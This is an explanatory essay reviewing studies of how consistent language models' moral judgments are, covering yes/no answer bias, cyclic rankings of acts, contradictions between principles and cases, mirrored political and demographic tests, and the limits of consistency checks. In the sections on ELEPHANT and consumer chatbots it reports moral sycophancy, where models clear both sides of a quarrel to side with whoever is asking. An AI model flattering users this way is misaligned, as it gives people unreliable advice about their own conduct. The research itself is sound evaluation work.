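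Agreement with "should" counted as endorsing the act, as did disagreement with "should not". By this measure, four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters endorsed the act 24% of the time in the first wording and 77% in the second. This means they disagreed with 76% of the sentences in the first wording and 77% in the second. A general tendency to disagree would produce this apparent reversal without any change in the models' judgments about hospitals or patients.

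Measured endorsement reached 100% with the longer sentences, which had the form "they should not pursue this goal if it means they must do this". Those sentences also add a goal and a condition, so Elkins and Chun don't attribute the effect to negation alone. The commercial models were mostly steadier, but they agreed with one another less often under simple negation (59%) than under the plain proposal (73%). Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, which rules out chance as the main cause. Reasoning reduced the sensitivity of one model, Grok 4.1, by 57%.

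A model could consistently reject both sentences if it judged the act optional. But when Elkins and Chun had people sort a sample of the responses into five categories, only 1 of 198 expressed such a view.

The human readers also found that the agree-or-disagree measure overcounted real endorsement by 38%, because it recorded hedges and refusals to take a side as verdicts. In 13% of the responses they coded, the model's reasoning contradicted its decision. A language model judge could not replace the human readers, because it also recorded abstentions as verdicts.

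### Taking a "no" apart

When a yes/no question comes with the usual instruction to "answer yes or no", "no" is a verdict, a word and the last option listed. A model could be biased toward any of the three. Repeating the same question won't show which, because the three always occur together.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separated them by varying each independently. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them with the story word for word as in Cheung and colleagues' materials, and first asked models for ratings instead of verdicts. A model rated how acceptable an act was on a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, with the high end meaning "acceptable" in half the questions and "unacceptable" in the other half. It rated both the act and its alternative, using three wordings for each. These variations make 24 equivalent questions per dilemma,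 each asked in a fresh conversation. The average of the ratings, converted to a scale from −1 to +1, is the model's *stance*, *θ*, where +1 means full support for breaking the rule to achieve the greater benefit.

The next step was to force a yes or no, once to "Do you approve?" and once to "Do you oppose?" If a model's view is stable and it treats the two as opposites, its chances of saying yes to them should add up to 1. The bias is the departure from that sum:

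*b* = Pr(yes to "approve") + Pr(yes to "oppose") − 1.

It is −1 for a model that always says no and +1 for one that always says yes.

Then came the order of the options. If *b*₁ is the bias when the instruction is "yes or no" and *b*₂ the bias when it is "no or yes", then

word = (*b*₁ + *b*₂) / 2 and order = (*b*₁ − *b*₂) / 2.

A pull towards the word "no" lowers both *b*₁ and *b*₂. A pull towards whatever comes last lowers *b*₁ and raises *b*₂, so it disappears from the average and appears in the difference. The two parts add up to *b*₁, the bias that an ordinary test would report. These are the results for two Claude models:

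| Model | Bias with "yes or no" | Order | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.86 | −0.33 | −0.53 |
| Haiku 4.5 with reasoning | −0.39 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

A bias of −0.86 means that Haiku said yes to only 7% of the questions, averaged over approving and opposing. These figures exclude the 28% of trials in which it refused or gave no usable answer. Sonnet's bias would have been +0.04 with the options reversed, so a tester who wrote "no or yes" would have found almost no bias. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had biases within 0.04 of zero.

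The last step replaced the words with labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and then swapped the labels so that the letter and the verdict varied separately. If Haiku and Sonnet had been biased toward the negative verdict itself, they should have kept rejecting things when they answered by letter. On average they hardly did, and the bias attached to the verdict was close to zero for every leading model in this first round, although the estimate for Haiku was imprecise. Haiku's bias toward the last option was −0.57 with letters, even stronger than with words.

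Huang accepts that the bias Cheung and colleagues found is real and disputes only what it consists of. Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of −0.12 with their original closing questions and +0.01 when the order was balanced. But the margin of error on the second figure runs from −0.12 to +0.16, so a moderate bias towards one of the words could have gone undetected.

### Stable ratings and unstable verdicts

The ratings were much steadier than the verdicts. Across the 24 equivalent questions, a leading model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.12 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1. When models could describe their preferred course of action in their own words, most chose in line with their ratings, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.90. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, with a correlation of 0.31.

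A simple model connects the two kinds of answer. Let *P* be the probability that the model's verdict supports the act. Then

*P* = *σ*((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *m* is how far the wording or order pushes the model, and its sign depends on which way the question is put. The number *s* measures how gradually the verdict changes with the stance, so a more decisive model has a smaller *s*. For Sonnet 4.6, the push from the order of the options was about 0.13, and *s* was between 0.14 and 0.19. If *s* is 0.16, reversing the options moves the probability of support from 31% to 69% when the model favours neither side (*θ* = 0), and from 95% to 99% when it clearly favours the act (*θ* = 0.6).

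The format of a question therefore matters most when a model does not clearly favor one answer, as with the verdicts on Reddit quarrels, which change easily. A small average bias may only mean that the tester chose easy cases.

Huang checked this account by using Haiku's ratings of ten new dilemmas to predict its yes/no answers, before decoding any of the answers. The predicted average pull towards the word "no" was −0.44, and the observed pull was −0.49. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the order. The account describes the model's general tendency fairly well, but a user can't use it to identify which answers to distrust.

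Steady ratings don't guarantee a steady verdict. If a model's average stance is +0.1 and its ratings vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.2, about three in ten wordings will produce a negative rating and reverse the verdict. Some models are steady because they hardly distinguish between cases. Ratings from Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model, varied no more than those from some leading models, mostly because it rated nearly every dilemma near the middle of the scale.

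### A larger sample and a different answer

Huang later expanded the study in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using ten models in 23 configurations and more than 1.35 million calls. The main comparisons used 18 of the dilemmas, because several models refused to discuss the two about a vet. The largest biases still came from words and positions, but the bias attached to the verdict was no longer close to zero everywhere.

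GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a verdict bias of +0.42 when it answered with the letters A and B. It chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, averaged over questions about approving and opposing. Numerals and plus and minus signs gave nearly the same result. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini also leaned towards affirming, by 0.2 to 0.3 in most versions. Luna's bias was only −0.03 when it answered with "yes" and "no" and the order was balanced. Presumably a bias towards the affirmative verdict and a bias against the word "yes" cancelled out, so a standard test would have missed both.

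The result also depended on how the question was reversed. Cheung and colleagues had asked about the alternative course of action, as one might ask whether to kill the deer and then whether to leave it alive, rather than swapping "approve" for "oppose". When Huang rewrote the questions in that style, Luna's verdict bias shrank from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero, and a bias towards the word "no" appeared. The overall bias of Haiku 4.5 grew from −0.74 to −0.94 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from −0.91 to −0.96. The sizes of the components therefore depend on both the model and how the questions are asked, and a claim that the bias lies "in the wording" or "in the verdict" holds only for the questions the tester used.

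Honest indecision could explain why a model says no to both "approve" and "oppose" in individual cases, but it is unlikely to explain the large biases. The two words are not true opposites, so a person or a model unsure about the deer could say no to both without making a mistake. However, Huang points out that the models took a side in 97.5% of their free-text answers, when nothing forced them to. Indecision also doesn't explain the difference between models. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but Sonnet's pull towards "no" was −0.70 and GPT-5.4 mini's was −0.03.

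### From a wrong answer to a bad judgment

When Haiku answers that it neither approves of an act nor opposes it, the person who asked gets no usable advice. But as with slips, the fault may lie in the answer rather than the judgment. If the error arises only when the model puts its judgment into words, a developer could fix it by changing how the question is asked. Huang found that every model had a bias below 0.1 when it chose directly between two described courses of action.

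The ratings and the yes/no answers are both outputs of the model. The best reason to call the ratings its real judgment and the yes/no answers a distortion is that the ratings agree with one another across many formats and, for most models, with what the model chooses in its own words. This agreement is evidence of a stable view, but only under the conditions Huang varied. The stories stayed the same, and retelling a story can change a model's verdict far more often than small edits do. The ratings could also be stable because the models had seen these published dilemmas in training.

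The deer shows what further work would involve. Lee and colleagues ask two questions about each scenario. A tester could add two more in which "yes" stands for inaction: "Will you leave the deer as it is?" while the friend waits, and "Will you let your friend go on?" when the friend is about to act. The four answers then separate explanations that the original pair runs together:

| Tendency | Have it killed? | Stop your friend? | Leave it as it is? | Let your friend go on? |
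|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours killing the deer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Opposes killing the deer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prefers inaction | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drawn to the word "no" | No | No | No | No |

The last two rows show the same answers to the first two questions, which are the only ones in the benchmark. If a model gave the third pattern with the order of the options balanced, and again with neutral labels, it would have a preference for inaction that the answer format couldn't explain.

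## Logically related questions and mirrored cases

Suppose a charity has to close one of three services: a night shelter, a food bank or a legal advice desk. The director uses a model to compare the closures two at a time. In the model's answers, closing the shelter would be worse than closing the food bank, closing the food bank would be worse than closing the advice desk, and closing the advice desk would be worse than closing the shelter. These three answers cannot all be correct, although any two of them could be.

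To see why, give each closure a number *u* for how bad it is, so that the worse of two closures has the higher number. The answers would then require

*u*(shelter) > *u*(food bank) > *u*(advice desk) > *u*(shelter),

which makes a number greater than itself. No ranking of the three closures can produce these answers, so they violate transitivity. Such a *cycle* also makes the advice depend on the order of the questions. If the director starts with the shelter and the food bank, closing the food bank is the lesser evil, but closing the advice desk is better still, so she closes the advice desk. If she starts with the food bank and the advice desk, she ends up closing the shelter.

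### Ranking seven acts

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for cycles in the judgments of five models. It uses one-sentence descriptions of bad behavior, each breaking one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The principles come from moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to sort people's moral concerns. In one fairly mild set, a man whips his pony for breaking loose, a soccer player fakes a foul, and a coach celebrates with the team that just beat his.

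Five models each judged which of two acts was morally worse, for all 21 pairs from a set of seven acts. The researchers used six sets, ranging from severe to mild, and ran each set twice, swapping the order of the acts in every pair the second time. This gave 12 runs per model, or 60 in total. The models answered "1" or "2", and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking many times. This ruled out Claude, which does not make those probabilities available.

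They then applied three tests. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that the model calls *x* worse than *y*. A set passes the first test if there is a ranking such that *P*(*x*, *y*) ≥ ½ whenever *x* ranks above *y*. The second test raises the threshold to 0.9, so the model has to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. The third allows a model to have several rankings and draw one at random for each comparison, which might suit a model that reflects several defensible moral views.

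| Model | Fits one ranking | Fits it decisively | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

The answers passed the first test 36 times out of 60, far more often than random answers would. There are about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 either-or questions, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) match a ranking of seven acts. Most failures were also small. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 possible trios of acts formed a cycle, compared with about nine for random answers.

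Some of those cycles were stable. GPT-5.2 compared a staff member who talks over the mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. Its answers formed the same cycle in both orders, and so did DeepSeek's.

The second test measures decisiveness more than consistency. A judge who thinks faking a foul is only slightly worse than ignoring a curfew could reasonably call it worse 60% of the time, and would fail. The figure of 8 out of 60 therefore doesn't mean the models contradicted themselves in the other 52.

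The third test is demanding in another way. For any three acts, a mixture of rankings requires

*P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − *P*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

If a model always calls *x* worse than *y* and *y* worse than *z*, then every ranking it draws on must place *x* above *z*, so it can't be undecided about which of *x* and *z* is worse. Seven acts impose further conditions, so the researchers used a computer to search for a blend of the 5,040 possible rankings that reproduced all 21 pairwise probabilities.

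A mixture of consistent rankings could still produce a cycle. If a model draws equally on the rankings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy*, each ordered from worst to best, it will call *x* worse than *y*, *y* worse than *z*, and *z* worse than *x*, each two times out of three. Its most likely answers then form a cycle, much as majority votes can when every voter is consistent. But a mixture explains none of the 24 failing sets, because all 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit a single ranking.

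### Rankings that turn upside down

Swapping the two acts in every pair should not change which act is worse. Yet in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level (87%), the swap led to a different ranking or different cycles. In eight of them, it changed whether the choices fitted any ranking.

The 87% counts small and large changes alike. In the most severe set, GPT-5.2 only reversed the order of two adjacent cases in its ranking, which changed one of 21 comparisons. Llama 4 reversed 20 of the 21 comparisons in the set with the pony. In the original order, it ranked whipping the pony second worst and the coach's celebration least bad of the seven. After the swap, it ranked the coach worst and the man with the whip second least bad.

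Llama 4 passed the first transitivity test both times, which is possible because transitivity only requires the answers within one run to be consistent with each other. If a tester always lists the acts in the same order and a model always picks the first one listed, its choices form a perfect ranking. Swapping the acts then reverses the ranking without creating any cycles. A near-total reversal like Llama 4's suggests that position decided most of its choices. Neither a transitivity test nor an invariance check can replace the other, so a tester has to use both.

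### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers before they analyze them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people had in an earlier experiment. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities had.

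The paper calls this an *aggregation artifact* and reports that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the one it gave for the fourth severity level, in both orders.

A simple example shows how an average can mislead. Suppose a model calls *x* worse than *y* 95% of the time when *x* comes first and 35% of the time when *x* comes second. The average is 65%, which looks like a mild and steady preference, but the model doesn't show one in either order. Averaging can also create a cycle. In an example from the paper, two sets of choices have these probabilities:

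| | *P*(*x*, *y*) | *P*(*y*, *z*) | *P*(*x*, *z*) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | None (a cycle) |

Averaging over the two orders is still a sensible way to cancel a preference for one position, and it may leave the model's real leaning. But the charity's director will probably ask each question once, in one order, and she can't judge from the average how far to trust that answer. Averaging over the severity levels is harder to defend, since each level describes different acts. People rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation at every level. The models' shared ranking may therefore show only that they think whipping a pony is worse than cheering for the wrong team, and reveal little about how they weigh care against loyalty in general.

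The researchers accept a version of this limitation. Human raters had assigned the acts to principles and severity levels, and nobody checked whether the models would sort them the same way. The claims about moral values depend on those labels, but the cycles don't, because a model's judgments of seven acts either fit a ranking or don't, whatever principles the acts break.

The researchers also switched off reasoning in all five models, because the method reads the first word of the answer. A model that reasons before answering may reach a different conclusion, and the researchers leave open whether its rankings would be more orderly. The acts in a set were fairly close in severity, which makes the test harder than one with obvious differences, such as Lazar's ladders.

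### Principles applied to cases

A model may also state a principle and then contradict it when judging a case. If it says that lying to a patient is always wrong, but that a nurse did nothing wrong when she lied to a patient about his scan, the two answers can't both be true. Logicians write *O*(*p*) for "*p* is obligatory" and *P*(*p*) for "*p* is permissible". The statements *O*(*p*) and *P*(not *p*) contradict each other, since an act can't be obligatory if we may leave it undone.

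Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, used this kind of logic to test whether models apply one school of ethics consistently. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia wakes up terrified every morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says that he is at the grocery store. Each scenario came with three prompts in the language of duty (deontology), three about consequences (utilitarianism) and three about character (virtue ethics). Every prompt ended with the question of whether "this" was morally correct. Software based on Google's Gemini, together with human annotators, translated the replies into logical statements. For each scenario and school, the researchers then checked each pair of the three replies for contradictions.

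They report contradiction rates of up to 78%, which is seven of the nine pairs in the dementia scenario with the language of duty. Their tables imply 9 contradictions in 36 pairs for deontology, 7 in 36 for utilitarianism and 3 in 36 for virtue ethics, or 19 in 108 (about 18%) overall. Each model has only three comparisons per scenario and school, so a single contradiction moves its rate by 33 percentage points. The models were also small (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B). Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results can't be compared with how much its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

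The prompts may have caused some of the contradictions. Two of the deontological prompts about the mother ask about opposite acts. One describes lying to her as a violation of the duty to be truthful, while the other describes telling her the truth as rigid rule-following that harms her. A model could give these two questions the same answer or different answers without contradicting itself.

In another scenario, a library manager can spend money on busy branches or spread it across small ones. In one utilitarian prompt, funding the small branches would do more good than adding convenience for city dwellers. In the next, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. The predicted outcomes differ, so a consistent utilitarian should give different advice.

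The translation raises further doubts. In its first reply to the library scenario, Llama wrote that funding the small branches is morally justifiable and correct, which the translation turns into an obligation. In its second reply, Llama wrote that favoring the busy branches could also be justifiable. Two policies can both be justifiable, so the contradiction comes only from the word "obligation".

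The contradiction in the dementia example is weaker still. One reply says the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and the other says it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. The translation treats each "depends on" as "if and only if", and the researchers then note that the two conditions don't mean the same thing. But the conditions are compatible, and most people would probably accept both.

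In the third worked example, a manager has to decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee for repeated violations. According to one reply, dismissal may be the only correct option if the company values strict adherence to its policies. According to the other, the manager should explore alternatives first. The manager could follow both replies by looking for an alternative and dismissing the employee after finding none. So none of the three worked examples is a clear contradiction.

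Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translating hedged replies into logic can lose nuance and that the prompts may contain unintended cues. They still conclude that developers should establish that a model is coherent before asking whether it is aligned with human values. The conclusion may be right, but these results support it only weakly.

In a better test, a model would accept or reject an exact principle, such as "it is always wrong to lie to someone with dementia", and later judge cases that the principle clearly covers. The facts would have to stay the same, and the model would have to give a verdict. A careful model may reject every principle that has no exceptions. It would then pass easily, because the principles it could still accept, such as "lying is usually wrong", don't settle any particular case.

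### Two sides of one quarrel

Nokhiz and colleagues include *universalizability* among the requirements of consistent moral reasoning. The philosopher R. M. Hare made this idea central to his theory of ethics in the mid-20th century. Anyone who judges that Anna was wrong to read Ben's diary must make the same judgment about everyone who does the same thing in relevantly similar circumstances. The judgment can depend on what the people are like and what they did, but not on who they are or which of them is asking.

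*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for excessive agreement with users, tested this requirement on 1,591 posts about quarrels from r/AmItheAsshole whose writers the forum had cleared of blame. GPT-4o retold each quarrel from the other person's side. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who called her young and stupid during an argument about birth control. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. The models judged the two versions separately and could answer only that the narrator was or was not at fault.

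The researchers call it *moral sycophancy* when a model clears both narrators. If *s*(*p*) is 1 when the model clears the narrator of post *p* and 0 when it doesn't, the score for *N* pairs of posts *p*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ′ is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*(*p*ᵢ) · *s*(*p*ᵢ′).

The average across 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 48%. GPT-4o, for example, told both the mother and the daughter that they were not at fault, while a Gemini model blamed the mother in both versions.

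Asking a model about a dispute from both sides separates flattery from unusual moral views. A model that clears someone whom the forum blames may be flattering the user or may just disagree with the forum. If it just has unusual views, it should still take the same side whoever tells the story. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, criticizes ELEPHANT's other scores for counting warmth as sycophancy, but describes the paired test as a more direct measure of whether endorsement depends on the user.

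Clearing both narrators in a quarrel isn't always a contradiction, though Klem and Peters (2026) argue in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that siding with both requires inconsistent moral judgments. In one pair they present as an example of moral sycophancy, a 15-year-old got angry because their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the retold version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. It may have been reasonable both for the teenager to be annoyed and for the mother to go out. The forum has a verdict for quarrels in which nobody is at fault, but the models couldn't choose it. A stricter test would have each narrator ask which of the two was more to blame, as in the example of the flatmates with the unpaid bill.

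The score also can't distinguish taking the narrator's side from a general reluctance to blame anyone. A model that cleared 70% of all narrators at random would clear both narrators in 49% of pairs, which is about the average Cheng and colleagues found. A tester could separate the two by also asking whether the other person in the story was at fault, since a model that sided with the narrator would blame that person and a generally lenient one would not. The score also fails to detect bias against narrators, because a model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect 0%.

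### Retold quarrels and consumer chatbots

The two versions of a quarrel also need to contain the same facts. If a man's version leaves out that he shouted, a model that clears him may have judged correctly on what it was told. Wang (2026) audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the more faithful pairs lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. The study was a five-week course project, so its exact figures deserve some caution. Wang also found a sycophancy rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. Reasoning had made much less difference to how consistently the same two models judged quarrels across answer formats.

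Klem and Peters used 1,000 of the pairs to test newer models in the spring of 2026. Most researchers send their questions through an *API*, a connection for software developers, while the public uses a website or an app. The website may add instructions, filters and other features, so the same model can behave differently there. These are the shares of pairs in which each model cleared both narrators:

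| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Chance doesn't explain the gaps. Each pair went through the websites three times, and the result was the same all three times in 91.4% of cases. Setting the temperature to zero in the API also left the pattern unchanged for the three models that allowed it. Faulty retellings may have inflated all the figures, but they can't explain the gaps because both columns use the same pairs.

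Researchers who tested only the API would underestimate the rate of inconsistent judgments on ChatGPT-5.3's website by more than half, and they would overestimate the rate on DeepSeek's. Klem and Peters suggest that companies instruct their consumer products to be warm, which may make them more agreeable, but they could not test this. For DeepSeek, they consider whether a Chinese emphasis on social harmony encourages consistent judgments. That explanation does not fit the API result well, because the same company built both versions and the API version was the least consistent of all.

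They also warn against treating the forum's verdicts as moral truth. The paired test depends on those verdicts less than most tests do, because a model can take either side and still pass. But the main reason to think a model is wrong to clear both people is that the forum believed one of them was at fault.

### Swapping the people in a dilemma

A tester can also keep the story and the narrator fixed and change only who the people are. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) gave nine models four dilemmas with three people in each. In two of them, the model has room for only one person, in a car on a snowy night or in a boat at sea. In the other two, it must choose one person to throw out of a sinking hot-air balloon or to hit with a car whose brakes have failed. The three people differ in a single attribute, such as race, or in a combination of two.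 The study collected 50,400 answers from models released up to early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A single answer proves nothing here, since a model that has to choose one of three people must choose somebody. The evidence lies in how often it chooses each. If *N*ₐ is the number of times a model picks the person with attribute *a*, the researchers calculate

*f*ₐ = *N*ₐ / Σ *N*,

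where the sum covers all the attributes in the group. A judge who thinks the attribute is irrelevant, and therefore chooses at random, will pick each person about a third of the time. Each combination of model, dilemma and attribute group had 50 answers, so chance alone could easily produce a share of 25% or 40%, but hardly one of 70%.

Xu and colleagues report significant biases in all nine models. The open models more often favored marginalized groups, and the commercial ones tended to favor mainstream groups. Preferences were stronger when the people differed in two attributes at once.

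Whether such a preference is a mistake depends on the attribute. The race group consists of an Asian, a Caucasian and an African person, and hardly anyone would defend choosing whom to save from drowning on that basis. The age group consists of an 8-year-old, a 35-year-old and a 70-year-old, and many people would save the child, who has the most life ahead and may tire first in the water. Disability could similarly matter, since a disabled person might be less able to survive a night in the snow. A model that always rescues the child therefore isn't biased in the same sense as one that always rescues the Caucasian person, although both deviate equally from choosing each person one third of the time.

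The prompt also forces a choice. Someone who thinks that race is irrelevant might want to draw lots, but the prompt asks for a name. A model without any moral preference may then choose on some other basis, such as who comes first in the list. Llama 2 had seemed to prefer the old to the young for this reason. Varying the order of the names would show whether the order affects the model's choice.

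### Political even-handedness

AI developers also use mirrored prompts to test whether their models treat opposing political sides alike. A tester might ask a model for a persuasive essay in favor of a wealth tax and, in a new conversation, for one against it. If the first request leads to four well-developed arguments and the second to one paragraph and a list of warnings, the model is helping one side more than the other.

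These two essays are supposed to reach opposite conclusions. An essay written on request doesn't express the model's own opinion, so the model doesn't contradict itself by arguing both sides. The model should be equally willing to help with both essays, and their effort and quality should match. A model that refused both requests would also be even-handed. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model's own political judgments are consistent, let alone correct.

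Someone has to decide which requests are true mirror images. Informed people disagree about both the facts and the values behind a wealth tax, so equal treatment seems fair. The evidence is overwhelmingly against the claim that vaccines cause autism, so a model that presented both positions as equally strong would mislead its users. Many political questions fall between these two cases, and people on opposite sides will often disagree about where.

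### When the difference matters

Universalizability requires the same verdict only when the cases have no relevant differences, and it doesn't specify which differences are relevant. Suppose a manager twice asks an employee out to dinner after being turned down, and the roles are reversed in the mirrored version. There is a good reason for a model to judge the manager more harshly, because the employee may be afraid of losing his job. Similarly, in the quarrel over dinner, the mother has a duty to see that her child gets fed, but the child has no such duty to her.

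A tester who counts every such difference as an error will overestimate a model's inconsistency. But accepting any explanation the model offers would be just as bad, since language models are good at finding reasons for an answer they have already given. The tester can partly avoid these problems by asking the model in advance whether the difference matters, as with killing and letting die.

A reason that the model gives afterwards can also be tested, because it applies to other cases. If the reason is that the manager's power over the employee's job makes the invitations worse, the model should be just as strict when the manager is a woman and the employee is a man, and more lenient if the two work for different companies. If its verdicts don't follow this pattern, they contradict the reason it gave.

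## Why passing the checks gives little support

Three judges could pass every consistency check and still contradict one another. One is a strict utilitarian, who thinks an act is wrong if some alternative would have produced more happiness, counting the happiness of animals as well as people. Another is a strict Kantian, who thinks lying and certain other acts are wrong whatever their consequences. The third reasons like the utilitarian but gives animals no weight. A tester asks them about a lie that comforts a dying man and hurts nobody, and about a painful experiment on a thousand mice that makes a shampoo slightly gentler.

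| Judge | Is the lie wrong? | Is the experiment wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes |
| Kantian | Yes | Yes |
| Gives animals no weight | No | No |

The Kantian can condemn the experiment on Kant's grounds that cruelty to animals makes people callous towards one another. Any two of these judges disagree about at least one case, so at most one of the three is right about every case.

Yet all three can be consistent. Each applies a fixed rule to the facts, so rewording a question without changing the facts doesn't change the verdict. The utilitarian and the judge who ignores animals rank acts by total happiness, a single number, so their rankings can't contain a cycle. The Kantian can avoid cycles by ranking violations in a fixed order. None of the three rules depends on who is asking, so swapping the roles in a quarrel makes no difference.

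This problem is also an objection to *coherentism*, the theory that beliefs are justified because they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls it the alternative systems objection: for any coherent system of beliefs, there are others that are just as coherent and incompatible with it. If a tester asks 20 yes-or-no questions and no answer settles any other, there are 2²⁰ ways to answer them without contradiction, or about a million, and only one is right on every question. Rewording the questions exposes judges who change their answers, but it doesn't show which set of answers is right.

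Checks that rely on moral premises exclude more judges than purely logical checks do. Someone who thinks theft is worse the farther north it happens would pass every logical check, but would fail if the tester moved a theft from Rome to Oslo and expected the same verdict. She expects this because she already believes that latitude is irrelevant. She could also catch the judge who ignores animals, by replacing the mice with human babies who feel the same pain. But that judge disagrees with her about whether species matters. To exclude more mistaken judges, she has to put more of her own moral beliefs into the checks, and the result then depends on whether those beliefs are right.

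### Answers that never conflict

A judge that answers "it depends" to every question would also pass every check, because it would give the same reply to every rewording, never affirm both a claim and its negation, and never call one act worse than another. Its answer may be true most of the time. Real models sometimes do something similar. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models reply freely to Reddit quarrels, about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. A tester can insist on a yes or a no, but the model may then give an answer it would not otherwise have given.

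Another judge might answer each new question by tossing a coin and remembering the result. It would pass every rewording test, even though its verdict on lying to a patient would be unrelated to its verdict on lying to a friend. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that philosophers have overlooked this kind of case by assuming that attitudes are coherent whenever they are not incoherent. That assumption misses the difference between attitudes that support one another and attitudes that are unrelated.

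Most consistency checks detect only conflict, so they can't establish support. Lazar's ladders come closer to doing so, because they test whether a model's preference for one statement over another carries over to comparisons with further statements. But the three judges in the table would probably do well on that test too, since each has principles that connect its verdicts.

### How much a pass should change our minds

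Passing a set of checks is strong evidence that a judge is reliable only if unreliable judges pass much less often than reliable ones. Suppose that half of 1,000 judges are reliable, meaning that their verdicts are mostly right. If 95% of the reliable judges and 80% of the unreliable ones pass, then 475 reliable and 400 unreliable judges pass. A judge who passes therefore has a 475 in 875 chance of being reliable, or about 54%, only slightly above the initial 50%. Of the 125 judges who fail, only 25 are reliable, so a failure lowers the chance to 20%.

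This is an application of Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds after a pass = odds before × Pr(pass | reliable) / Pr(pass | unreliable).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence. For a pass it is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. For a failure it is 0.05/0.20, which cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were.

If unreliable judges instead pass only 10% of the time, 475 reliable judges and 50 unreliable ones pass, so a judge who passes has about a 90% chance of being reliable. This chance is higher than before only because fewer unreliable judges pass, since reliable judges still pass at the same rate.

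These percentages are invented. Measuring the real ones for moral judgment would require already knowing which judges are reliable, which would make the checks unnecessary.

Running many weak checks adds limited support, because a judge with a wrong principle passes the twentieth set for the same reason that it passed the first. If every set were an independent test, ten passes would raise the chance that a judge is reliable from 50% to 85%, and twenty would raise it to 97%. Suppose instead that half of the unreliable judges have fixed but mistaken principles and pass as often as the reliable ones, while the other half are erratic and pass 65% of the time. Unreliable judges still pass 80% of the time on average, so a single pass still raises the chance to 54%. Ten passes now raise it only to about 66%. By then nearly all the erratic judges have failed a set, and about two reliable judges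 remain for every consistently mistaken one, so further passes cannot raise the chance above 67%.

### Why a capable system passes easily

Mistaken judges fail consistency checks when their mistakes vary with the wording, the order of the options or the identity of the person asking. A more capable system should make fewer mistakes of this kind. For example, GPT-4 had far fewer strong negation failures than GPT-3.5 on the forecasting questions. A more capable system is better at noticing that two questions are the same, keeping track of the word "not" and working out what a principle implies for a new case, but it can have all of these skills without having correct moral principles.

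In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks superintelligent systems could become good at philosophy simply by becoming more intelligent, as humans did even though evolution did not select them for true philosophical beliefs. But he also says that careful reflection might only make a system's beliefs more consistent with one another, in which case a system with the wrong starting points would remain in error.

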